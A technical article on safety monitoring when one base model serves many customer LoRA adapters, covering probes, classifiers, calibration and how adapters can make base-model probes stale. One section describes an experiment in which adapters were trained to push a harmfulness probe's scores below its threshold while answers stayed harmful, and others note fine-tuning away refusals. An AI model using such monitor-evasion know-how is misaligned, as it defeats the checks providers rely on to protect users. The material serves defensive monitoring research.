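# Runtime safety monitoring when one base model serves thousands of customer adapters

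## What do thousands of adapters share, and what does a safety monitor read?

Runtime safety monitoring means checking for harmful requests and answers while a language model is serving users. The monitor is separate software, usually a classifier, that scores each prompt or answer and flags any that score high enough. Monitoring is simplest when a company runs a single model for everybody, because its engineers can build the monitor for that model and test the two together.

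Monitoring is harder for companies that sell fine-tuning. A customer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, and the provider trains a variant of its model on them. Running a full copy of the model for every customer would be very expensive, so the provider often keeps one copy, the *base model*, in memory and applies a small set of customer-specific weights, an *adapter*, to each request. Customers who share a server this way are its *tenants*. A monitor fitted to the base model then has to work on every tenant's variant, and there can be thousands.

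### A small correction to a large matrix

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is the token's *activation* there. Most of the work inside a layer consists of multiplying activations by large matrices of weights, and full fine-tuning changes every number in those matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the matrices alone and training a small correction beside each one. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. If x is the incoming vector and W the fixed matrix, then

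output = xW + xAB

Here A has as many rows as x has entries but only r columns, and B has r rows and as many columns as the output. The number r is the *rank*, commonly somewhere between 8 and 64, where W has thousands of rows and columns. The correction therefore squeezes x down to r numbers and spreads those back out to full width. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter does nothing at all, and training moves the model away from the base from there. (A constant, α/r, also multiplies the correction. It saves some retuning when somebody tries a different rank, and engineers can fold it into B.)

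For example, activations in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, have 4,096 entries, so a square weight matrix of that width holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 4,096 × 16 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or less than 0.8% of the original. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix. A model of this kind has a couple of hundred such matrices, so the base model takes up gigabytes while an adapter for all of them takes up megabytes.

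Public adapters look much like this example. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public adapters for seven popular base models and found a median rank of 16. Three quarters of them adapt all seven linear matrices in each transformer block, so an adapter usually changes the computation throughout the model. The median file for an 8-billion-parameter model is 160 MiB at four bytes per number, which is roughly 42 million numbers, or half a percent of the model's parameter count.

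Adapters for dense models take megabytes, but those for mixture-of-experts models can take gigabytes and are larger relative to the base model. Mixture-of-experts models split part of each layer into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. An adapter may then need its own pair of matrices for every expert. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 GB for Llama3 8B, a 16 GB model, but 6.18 GB for Qwen3 30B A3B, a 60 GB model with 128 experts per layer.

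Even so, adapters save a lot of storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB with their method, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

### One batch through a shared server

The provider can run an adapted model in two ways. It can merge AB into W once, which gives an ordinary model that runs at ordinary speed, or it can leave W unchanged and compute xAB separately for every token. Merging is faster for a single adapter, but a merged copy serves only one customer. Hu and colleagues noted that merging makes it awkward to process requests for different adapters together.

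That matters because a model generates an answer one token per step, and at each step the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, whether it is serving one request or thirty. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) measured a generation step on short sequences at 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32. The 31 extra requests add only two milliseconds, provided they all use the same weights. Punica and *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which was described a few weeks later, were the first systems to make batching this efficient for customers with different adapters. Their method is now called *multi-LoRA serving*.

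Suppose three requests reach such a server at about the same time, two for a law firm's adapter and one for a hospital's.

1. Each request carries a prompt and the identifier of an adapter. The scheduler checks whether the GPU has room for the request's KV cache (stored intermediate results for the tokens so far, which the model would otherwise have to recompute at each step) and whether the adapter is already on the GPU.
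2. The law firm's adapter is there. The hospital's is in the machine's main memory, so the server starts copying it across. In Punica the copy takes about 2 milliseconds and a generation step about 30, so the GPU carries on with the law firm's requests and the hospital's request joins at the next step.
3. At each weight matrix, the server stacks the current vectors of all three requests into one block and multiplies the block by W in a single operation. This is the expensive part, and the tenants share it.
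4. A special GPU routine then takes each row of the block and applies that row's own A and B. The two law-firm rows go through together, the hospital's row separately. The server adds the results to the shared product.
5. The sums go on to the next layer. After the last layer each request has one new token. Finished requests leave the batch, waiting ones take their places, and adapters that no current request needs can give up their space.

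For request i, the earlier formula becomes output = xᵢW + xᵢAₖBₖ, where k is the adapter specified in request i.

Most of the remaining difficulty is memory. S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and copies the active ones to the GPU, where they share a memory pool with the KV cache. The pool is divided into pages the width of one activation, so an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16 pages, the same space as a cache entry for 16 tokens. S-LoRA also uses the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need and fetches them early. On one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, Sheng and colleagues served Llama-7B at 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The comparison system, which held a merged copy of the model for each adapter, served 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100. S-LoRA's throughput barely falls as the collection grows because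 the number of adapters in any one batch stays about the same.

Both pioneering systems date from 2023. Kliukovkin counted 62 published systems for the problem by November 2026, half of them from that year. The pioneers' code is now archived, but their ideas became standard. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines, both load adapters while running and batch different adapters together with routines derived from the early work.

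Few papers test thousands of adapters, though. Among the 47 systems whose papers give a figure, the median main experiment used 20 adapters. Only ten papers report any run with 1,000 or more, and those runs often used random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. Production collections can be larger. The LoRAServe paper reports more than a thousand adapters deployed for one model in one region, with the top five receiving over 70% of the requests. If that is typical, most tenants of a large service send it very little traffic, which matters for checking a monitor tenant by tenant. Kliukovkin also found that none of the 62 systems deals with whether to admit an untrusted adapter. The serving literature treats an adapter as a load to place and schedule, and leaves its effect on the model's behaviour to others.

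### Three kinds of monitor

That department has three main tools, and they differ in what they read.

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the served model's activations. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, then sums the products and a learned constant to get a score. For a model the width of Llama-7B, that means 4,097 learned numbers. A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the builder has to choose how to combine them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the standard linear probe as an average over all tokens. They found that it missed nearly every attack buried in a very long prompt, presumably because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. They designed probes that focus on the most suspicious stretch of text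 instead.

A *text classifier* is a separate model that evaluates the text of a prompt or response without access to the served model's internals. Most current ones are fine-tuned language models. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Meta's Llama Guard, which is built on Llama-2-7B, and WildGuard, which is built on Mistral-7B and also detects whether the model refused.

The third tool is a *prompted language model*, a general-purpose model with no special training for the job. It receives the text and an instruction to classify it as harmful or harmless. This monitor is the easiest to set up and the most expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the served model can double the cost of serving.

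*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested all three on the task of spotting conversations where a bad answer could do real damage, such as medical ones. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They ranked conversations by risk about as well as fine-tuned or prompted models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with around a millionth of the computation. They need so little because they reuse activations the served model already computes to answer, adding only a few multiplications. This reuse also causes the trouble with adapters, because the activations come from the adapted model.

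A monitor can check a request at several points. If it checks the prompt, it runs before the model has written anything and can read the whole text. Checking the answer is harder because users expect to see words as the model writes them, so a monitor that doesn't hold back the answer has to judge unfinished text, a tension that *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes. The monitor can wait for the full response, check each sentence as it ends, or check every token. *SentGuard* (2026) favors checking each sentence, arguing that single tokens carry too little meaning and set off false alarms. The timing of probes can vary too. In the software that *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes, a probe can run inline, where it can stop a request before the next token, or alongside the generation without delaying it.

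Large providers combine probes with larger monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers, with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer in the context of the prompt. It also adds a linear probe in front. The probe scores all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a larger classifier and a probe decide together. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe scores each prompt against two thresholds. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, prompts above the upper one are flagged, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. In both designs, a probe that needs little compute determines what reaches the more compute-intensive monitor. If an adapter pushes the scores of harmful prompts below the lower threshold in Kramár's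 cascade, the language model never receives them.

### What "calibrated on the base model" means

Building a probe takes labelled examples, a fitting step and a threshold. The harmfulness probe in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is typical. Duan ran up to 1,000 prelabelled prompts, half of them harmful where possible, through the base model and saved the activation of each prompt's last token. Duan then fitted a linear classifier to 70% of these activations and tested it on the other 30%.

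The fitted probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. The usual approach is to pick a tolerable false alarm rate and set the threshold to match. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a deployer who sets the threshold once, so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then leaves it there. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold would be the tenth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, these rates would produce 10,000 and 1,000 daily false alarms, respectively.

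Setting a low target for the false-alarm rate requires a fair amount of harmless data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% target with 95% confidence, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. The same calculation gives 299 for a 1% target. Both figures assume the calibration examples and the live traffic come from the same distribution.

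Three quantities describe how well the monitor works. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that score at or above the threshold, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful items that do. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

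A toy example shows why the last point matters. Suppose a probe gives ten harmless prompts the scores 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 33, 36, 40, 55 and 70, and four harmful prompts the scores 50, 65, 80 and 90. With the threshold at 60, one of the ten harmless prompts and three of the four harmful ones score above it. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 37 of the 40 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so AUROC is 37/40, or 0.925. Now suppose the model changes so that every score moves by the same amount.

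| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 75% | 0.925 |
| up by 10 | 20% | 100% | 0.925 |
| down by 15 | 0% | 50% | 0.925 |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the prompts doesn't change, but the monitor raises twice as many false alarms in one case and misses half of the harmful prompts in the other. Shire and Kim say that a monitor *fails closed* when its false-positive rate at least doubles and *fails open* when that rate falls to half or less. Someone who checked only AUROC after the change would miss both failures.

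A monitor can also be weak despite a high AUROC even when the model hasn't changed. McKenzie and colleagues' chosen probe design had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, but that a probe could be a useful first filter because a false alarm there only triggers a second check.

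A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the traffic it sees. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. They accepted this difference deliberately, choosing the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a lookalike. A tenant that sells security tools would have a rate closer to 6.7% even if its adapter changed no activations. Tenants differ from the calibration set in both their traffic and their weights, so a rise in one tenant's alarms could come from either.

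A probe's frozen weights and threshold both rely on what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the representation it reads will stay stable when the model changes. Engineers of serving systems don't rely on such stability. Kliukovkin notes that a KV cache computed under one adapter is generally invalid under another, even when the text is identical. A probe can tolerate some change in activations, but harmful and harmless prompts must stay separated along the direction it learned, and their scores must stay in the same place relative to the threshold. Text classifiers and prompted language models read text instead of activations, so the choice of adapter doesn't affect how they judge prompts. When they judge answers, however, they assume that the adapted model writes enough like the models whose answers were used to train and calibrate them.

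## How does an adapter change the activations that a probe reads?

In symbols, the score that a linear probe gives to an activation h is

score = w·h + b

where w stands for the learned weights, b for the learned constant and w·h for the weighted sum of the activation's entries. An adapter replaces h with some other vector, h + d. The new score is w·(h + d) + b, which differs from the old one by exactly w·d. Whatever else an adapter does to the model, only that number affects a frozen linear probe. (For a probe that averages over a prompt's tokens, the same formula holds with the average d.)

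The displacement d depends on both the prompt and the adapter. Probes usually read the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its output. An adapter changes a layer's output by adding the correction xAB to the results of the layer's own matrix multiplications, and by changing the incoming x through corrections in earlier layers. At any one matrix, the correction is always a mixture of the r rows of B, so it can point in only r independent directions. That limit disappears once the changes have passed through a few layers of attention and nonlinear functions.

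A low rank doesn't guarantee a small d either. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), rank-8 LoRA perturbations changed one measure of the representations' geometry by 0.06% at a scale of 0.001 and by 44.2% at a scale of 0.1.

### Why direction matters more than distance

The dot product w·d is the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine of a right angle is zero, so a displacement at right angles to w does not change the score, however long it is. For example, a probe with w = (1, 0) reads only the first number of a two-number activation. A displacement of (0, 20) changes its score by 1 × 0 + 0 × 20 = 0, while a displacement of (−1, 0), which is a twentieth as long, lowers the score by 1.

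Real activations have thousands of entries, and in so many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to any given w. A displacement in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length along w. It would have to be 64 units long to move the score as far as a one-unit displacement along w. Training doesn't push activations in random directions, so a tenant's adapter may move them further along w than this estimate suggests. Because the change in score depends so much on direction, the total distance that activations have moved is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

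### Shift, rotation and loss of signal

The damage depends on how w·d varies between prompts. Suppose the activations of harmless prompts are normally distributed around (0, 0) and those of harmful prompts around (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe is again w = (1, 0), with b = 0. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

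For clouds like these, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the formula AUROC = Φ(gap / (spread × √2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A gap of 3 and a spread of 1 give an AUROC of 0.983.

The table below shows how different adapters could affect this probe. The last column gives the AUROC of a new probe trained on the adapted model's own activations.

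| Effect of the adapter | Average score, harmless / harmful | AUROC, frozen probe | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 0.983 |
| shifts everything by (0, 20) | 0 / 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 0.983 |
| shifts everything by (−1, 0) | −1 / 2 | 0.983 | 37% | 0.983 |
| rotates everything by 30° | 0 / 2.6 | 0.967 | 61% | 0.983 |
| rotates everything by 60° | 0 / 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% | 0.983 |
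| rotates everything by 90° | 0 / 0 | 0.500 | 1% | 0.983 |
| pulls the harmful cloud in to (1.5, 0) | 0 / 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% | 0.856 |

In a *common shift*, d is the same for every prompt. The share of harmful prompts flagged can halve even though AUROC does not change, as in the earlier toy example.

In a *rotation*, d differs from prompt to prompt. The rotations in the table are around the centre of the harmless cloud, so the average harmless prompt doesn't move. At 60°, the centre of the harmful cloud moves from (3, 0) to (1.5, 2.6), and the average harmful prompt's score falls by 1.5 points. The two clouds are as far apart as before, but the distance between them along w has halved, so the probe ranks prompts less accurately.

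*Loss of signal* means that the clouds have moved closer together or blurred. In the last row, the average harmful prompt also scores 1.5 points lower, and all the frozen probe's results are the same as for the 60° rotation. Only training a new probe reveals the difference. A new probe reaches 0.983 after the rotation but at most 0.856 after the loss, because some of the information is gone from that layer.

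A real adapter can make all of these changes at once, and they need different repairs. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to test how much a new threshold would help. A pure shift cut accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. For a large shift, refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, refitting recovered only 17% to 37%. Varshney constructed these failures, so they don't show how often either happens in real models.

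### When the activations cannot change

If an adapter changes only the layers above L, the layer the probe reads, then d is exactly zero. A transformer runs its layers in order, so the activation that leaves layer L depends only on the text and the weights of layers 1 to L. Attention lets it draw on other tokens, but only on their activations from lower layers. The probe therefore computes the same score for a given text with or without the adapter, whatever the adapter's rank or training data.

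In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a restriction, freezing a model's lower layers, would stop customers from training away its refusals. They note that the original and fine-tuned models are bit-identical below the frozen boundary.

The guarantee covers a fixed text. The prompt is fixed because the customer's user writes it before the model runs, but the adapted model writes the answer, so the answer can change with the adapter. A probe that reads answers would apply the same calculation to a kind of text that may not have been in its calibration data.

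This limit would reduce customers' freedom to adapt the model, especially if the probe reads a late layer. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80, which would leave customers about 60% of the layers. Tsatsos picked layers by how well they separated safe from unsafe prompts. The typical choice for Llama-3.1-8B would leave customers the top 14 of 32 layers, and the one for Qwen2.5-14B only the top 7 of 48. The provider could leave customers more layers by probing an earlier one, but the probe might be weaker.

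Existing adapters would also be a problem, because most of the public ones Kliukovkin examined adapt every block of the model, so their owners would have to retrain them. It is hard to say whether the retrained adapters would be as good. Lee and colleagues froze the lower 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and trained an adapter on a hundred examples, five of them harmful. Its loss on unseen examples of the task fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, so it clearly learned something. But a test with a hundred training examples is weak evidence about whether a customer could teach the model a new field this way.

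The restriction also limits what a probe can be used for. When all hundred training examples were harmful, refusals fell to almost nothing on all six models that Lee and colleagues tested, even with the lower layers frozen. A probe below the boundary would still detect the harmful request, and a provider most needs that when the model has stopped refusing. But a probe in the same place would be unable to detect that a customer had trained the model to deceive users. It would give the same score on the same text before and after that training, because the adapter changes only the layers above it.

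A server could share KV-cache entries for the lower layers between tenants whenever the text matched, because those entries would no longer depend on the adapter.

### Which of these happens in practice?

Without such a restriction, training can shift activations, and the clearest case comes from an experiment designed to defeat a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained rank-64 adapters on every layer of two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. The training rewarded low scores from a harmfulness probe on the model's answers and penalised drift from the original model on benign text.

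When the probe was frozen, training brought the probe's part of the loss to zero, but the answers stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful an answer is from 0 to 1. Activations from harmful and harmless answers had both moved in the direction −w, and within five training steps the harmful ones had begun crossing the probe's fixed boundary. New linear probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

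A linear probe's score falls fastest in the direction −w, opposite to its weight vector w, whatever the activation, so training pushes every offending activation the same way. This makes it easy for the model to satisfy the objective by shifting all its activations, without treating harmful requests differently. When the researchers refitted the probe after each step, this no longer worked, and the probe's weight vector turned by up to about 90° as the model changed.

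An ordinary customer has no access to the provider's probe and no reason to train against it, so this is closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice. Lee and colleagues used a more ordinary method, training LoRA adapters on pairs of harmful requests and answers without involving the probe. Afterwards, the frozen probe usually still ranked prompts well, but its old threshold often classified them little better than guessing. The threshold did worst where the average score had moved furthest, which is what a shift would produce.

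Part of the movement may be common to fine-tuning in general. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared 48 fine-tuned models (four starting models, four datasets and three random seeds) and measured how far the average activation had moved along seven trait directions. One combination of those directions accounted for 78.6% of the variance. If that shared movement has a component along w, many tenants' scores will drift the same way even if their training data have nothing in common.

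Further training can also change the activations by more than a shift. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers on stories made from templates, so the facts in each story were known. Probes read facts such as a character's name or location from the activations. After 1,500 more training steps, probes fitted to the earlier model performed close to chance.

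Dingeto ran the same stories through both models and fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) from one set of activations to the other. About 7,000 unlabeled pairs of activations were enough to fit the map. It restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases, which rules out loss of signal as the explanation for the drop in performance. Later work uses maps of this kind for repair.

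Dingeto then tried simpler maps to find out what had changed. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required a change of rank 16 to 64 that also stretches or skews the space, while maps of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing. The change in these models was therefore more than a shift or rotation. The "about half" figure calls for caution because only one of the three pairs behind it compares a model with its own later version. The other two compare models trained from different random starting points.

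These models were also tiny, and Dingeto updated all of their weights, whereas a customer would train an adapter. But Duan found similar staleness and a similar repair in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. A project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also traced some failures of base-model probes on fine-tuned models partly to simple transformations of the activations.

Tsatsos got much more encouraging results with a frozen probe. He trained a harmfulness probe on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base on 800,000 examples. The *safety direction*, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones, had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. The probes' AUROC on XSTest, a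 set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

A frozen probe can still work after a 35° rotation partly because cosines fall slowly at small angles. If the clouds of activations are round and rotation is the only change, the probe keeps a share of the separation between them equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 94% at 20°, 82% at 35° and 50% at 60°. For the reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. By this rule, a 35° rotation should give the frozen probe an AUROC of about 0.886, and it scored 0.897.

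The second is that some of the turning seems to happen at right angles to w, where it doesn't change the probe's score. On the four reasoning models, the frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models and didn't hold consistently for the chat models.

Dingeto's probes collapsed and Tsatsos's survived, but the two studies tested different things. Dingeto's probes had to pick out one name from twenty in a small model trained from scratch. Tsatsos's probes tested for a broad property in large models that had finished their general training, which is much closer to a provider's situation. The successor models Tsatsos tested were full fine-tunes on far more data than most customers have, so an adapter would often change the model less. It could still do more damage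 to the probe if its smaller change lies along w.

Training can also remove the signal a probe reads, which is the hardest case to repair. In one of Dingeto's experiments, training pulled each activation towards a version of itself reconstructed from a text description. Probes could no longer read facts they had read before, and new probes failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, with an added objective that made 64 chosen words easy to detect in its activations. Ordinary fine-tuning without that objective then cut the AUROC of newly trained probes from about 0.99 to about 0.84 within 250 steps.

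*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the performance of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. The performance of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the decline. The other half could come from lost information, or from information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

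There is some reason to expect the harmfulness signal to last. Lee and colleagues found that base checkpoints without safety training separated harmful from benign prompts almost as well as the safety-trained models built on them. The distinction apparently comes from general pretraining, so a customer's adapter would have to undo part of that pretraining to remove it. Dingeto's 64 words had no such support from pretraining once the extra objective stopped.

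### Reading an angle between two directions

Many studies report a cosine between a direction in the old model and the same direction in the new one, and treat a value near 1 as proof that nothing has changed. Varshney's objection is that both directions are estimates from a limited number of prompts. Even in one unchanged model, two estimates from different prompts won't agree perfectly. For the usual method of subtracting one class's average from the other's, splitting the prompts into two halves gives an expected cosine of about

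1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/D

where n is the number of prompts per class, D is the number of entries in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the classes in units of the spread along a single dimension.

Varshney measured ρ at 33 to 61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 entries per activation. With 256 prompts per class, sampling alone gives cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, or an apparent rotation of 6° to 12°. With 50 prompts per class and a ρ of 33, the cosine would be about 0.90, an apparent rotation of 26° in an unmodified model. Varshney mainly questions a published cosine of 0.996 between a model and its *quantized* copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. The study that reported this cosine doesn't give its sample size, so readers can't tell whether 0.996 means that the direction survived quantization.

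This objection applies less to Tsatsos's angles, because he used the same prompts in both models and so much of the sampling noise is shared. For the reasoning models, the cosines corrected for noise were within 0.03 of the uncorrected ones. But the angles are weak evidence of a change specific to safety, because most of the 38 other directions he built from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

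Interpreting a rotation angle also requires a comparison. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), changing the text around the test items rotated the measured direction by about 68° without any change to the model, twice the largest rotation Tsatsos found. A tenant's standard prompt is this kind of surrounding text.

The choice of units also affects the cosine between two directions. Multiplying one entry of every activation by ten and dividing the matching probe weight by ten leaves every score the same but changes the angles between directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that probe weights and displacements of activations are different kinds of vector, and that a cosine between them is meaningful only after one has chosen how to measure length. Tsatsos found that, without rescaling, cosines for the safety direction in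 one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out, because a few entries with very large values dominated the result.

The quantity w·d has none of these problems, and a provider can measure it by running the same prompts through the model with and without the adapter. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones. If every score has shifted by the same amount, the points lie on a line with slope 1 and a nonzero intercept. A flatter slope or a wide scatter means that the scores have shifted by different amounts. The provider then needs labelled examples and a new probe to find out whether the signal has changed direction or disappeared.

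## Does a probe trained on the base model still tell harmful from harmless prompts?

Duan's benchmark from June 2026 is the largest experiment so far on how often an adapter spoils a probe's ranking. Duan trained probes on two open chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and froze the probes. Duan then altered the models in twelve ways and ran the same test prompts through the altered versions. Both models had already gone through chat training, so "base model" here means only the model that the adapters attach to.

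Two of the four probes are directly relevant to whether a monitor can still recognise a harmful prompt. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in WildGuardMix, a public labelled collection. What Duan calls the "refusal-compliance" probe also separates unsafe requests from safe ones, using prompts from XSTest, the set that Tsatsos used. Of the other two, the privacy probe detects personal data in a text, and the high-stakes probe separates synthetic prompts that share a topic but differ in how much could go wrong.

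Five of the twelve changes are quantization methods. Three are rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained on general instruction-following, on refusing unsafe requests and on rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more are the same adapters merged into the base model's weights. The last is a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. QLoRA keeps the base model's weights compressed, here to four bits each, while training the adapter.

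Duan read each model at six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different 85% of the training prompts. That makes 2 models × 4 tasks × 12 changes × 6 layers × 5 probes = 2,880 combinations, or *cells*. No public copies of Gemma were available for three of the quantization methods, which removed 360 cells and left 2,520.

Before the full run, Duan fixed two criteria for damage. A *big drop* is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an *operational failure* is an AUROC below 0.70 after the change. A cell counted only if its probe started at 0.75 or better, which all of them did. A fall of 0.05 would nearly double the errors of the median harmfulness probe. That probe started at 0.946, so it misranked 5.4% of the pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, and after the fall it would misrank 10.4%.

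| Change to the model | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter applied at runtime | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| the same adapters, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast doesn't depend on Duan's choice of cutoff. With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, quantization causes big drops less than 7% of the time, and every kind of adapter causes them more than 35% of the time. This makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour with fewer bits, while an adapter is meant to change it.

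Although the median loss under LoRA is too small to count as a big drop, 43% of cells had one. Some probes lost a great deal and others almost nothing, so the median is a poor estimate of the loss for any one tenant.

The QLoRA row looks worse than the LoRA rows, and Duan suggests that adapting a quantized model is riskier than quantizing or adapting alone. But some of the gap could come from the training data, because the QLoRA adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA rows also include the general and privacy adapters.

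### Which probes went stale

Across the four tasks, Duan's published rates of big drops range from 7.9% for the refusal-compliance probes to 57.1% for the privacy probes. These rates pool all twelve changes, and a third of the cells are quantization cells, which rarely had a big drop. Only 16 of the 840 did, and none of those was a high-stakes cell. From these counts, one can calculate the rates for the adapters alone (runtime, merged and QLoRA together), exactly for the high-stakes task and within a narrow range for the other three.

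| Probe | Median AUROC before | Big drops, all changes | Big drops, adapters only | Operational failures, adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 43% |
| harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6% |
| high stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 31% | 6% |
| refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

An adapter caused a big drop in about half of the harmfulness cells but in only about a tenth of the refusal-compliance cells, although both probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal-compliance figure is the noisiest of the four because Duan tested on only 30% of XSTest's 450 prompts.

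Part of the spread in losses probably comes from the probes' different starting AUROCs. A probe whose two classes are far apart can lose much of that separation before it misranks many pairs. By the rule from the previous section, a 35° rotation leaves 82% of the separation between two round clouds. Applied to the starting AUROCs in the table, this rule predicts losses of 0.015 for refusal-compliance, 0.024 for high stakes, 0.040 for harmfulness and 0.048 for privacy. Duan found the same order, which the rule reproduces with an identical rotation in all four cases.

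The privacy probes' median loss over all changes was 0.089, nearly four times that of the harmfulness probes. Duan suggests that harmfulness is a broad theme, whereas the presence of a phone number or an address is a fine detail, which the model may store in directions that training easily displaces. Training on privacy data probably also contributed, but it can't be the whole cause. In a smaller grid of 216 cells that Duan used to test repairs, the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, and only one of those was the privacy adapter.

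The harmfulness probes in that grid lost the most under safety training and just 0.017 under the privacy adapter. But an adapter does not always damage probes for the subject it trains on. The refusal-compliance probes stayed fairly stable even when the adapter retrained refusals.

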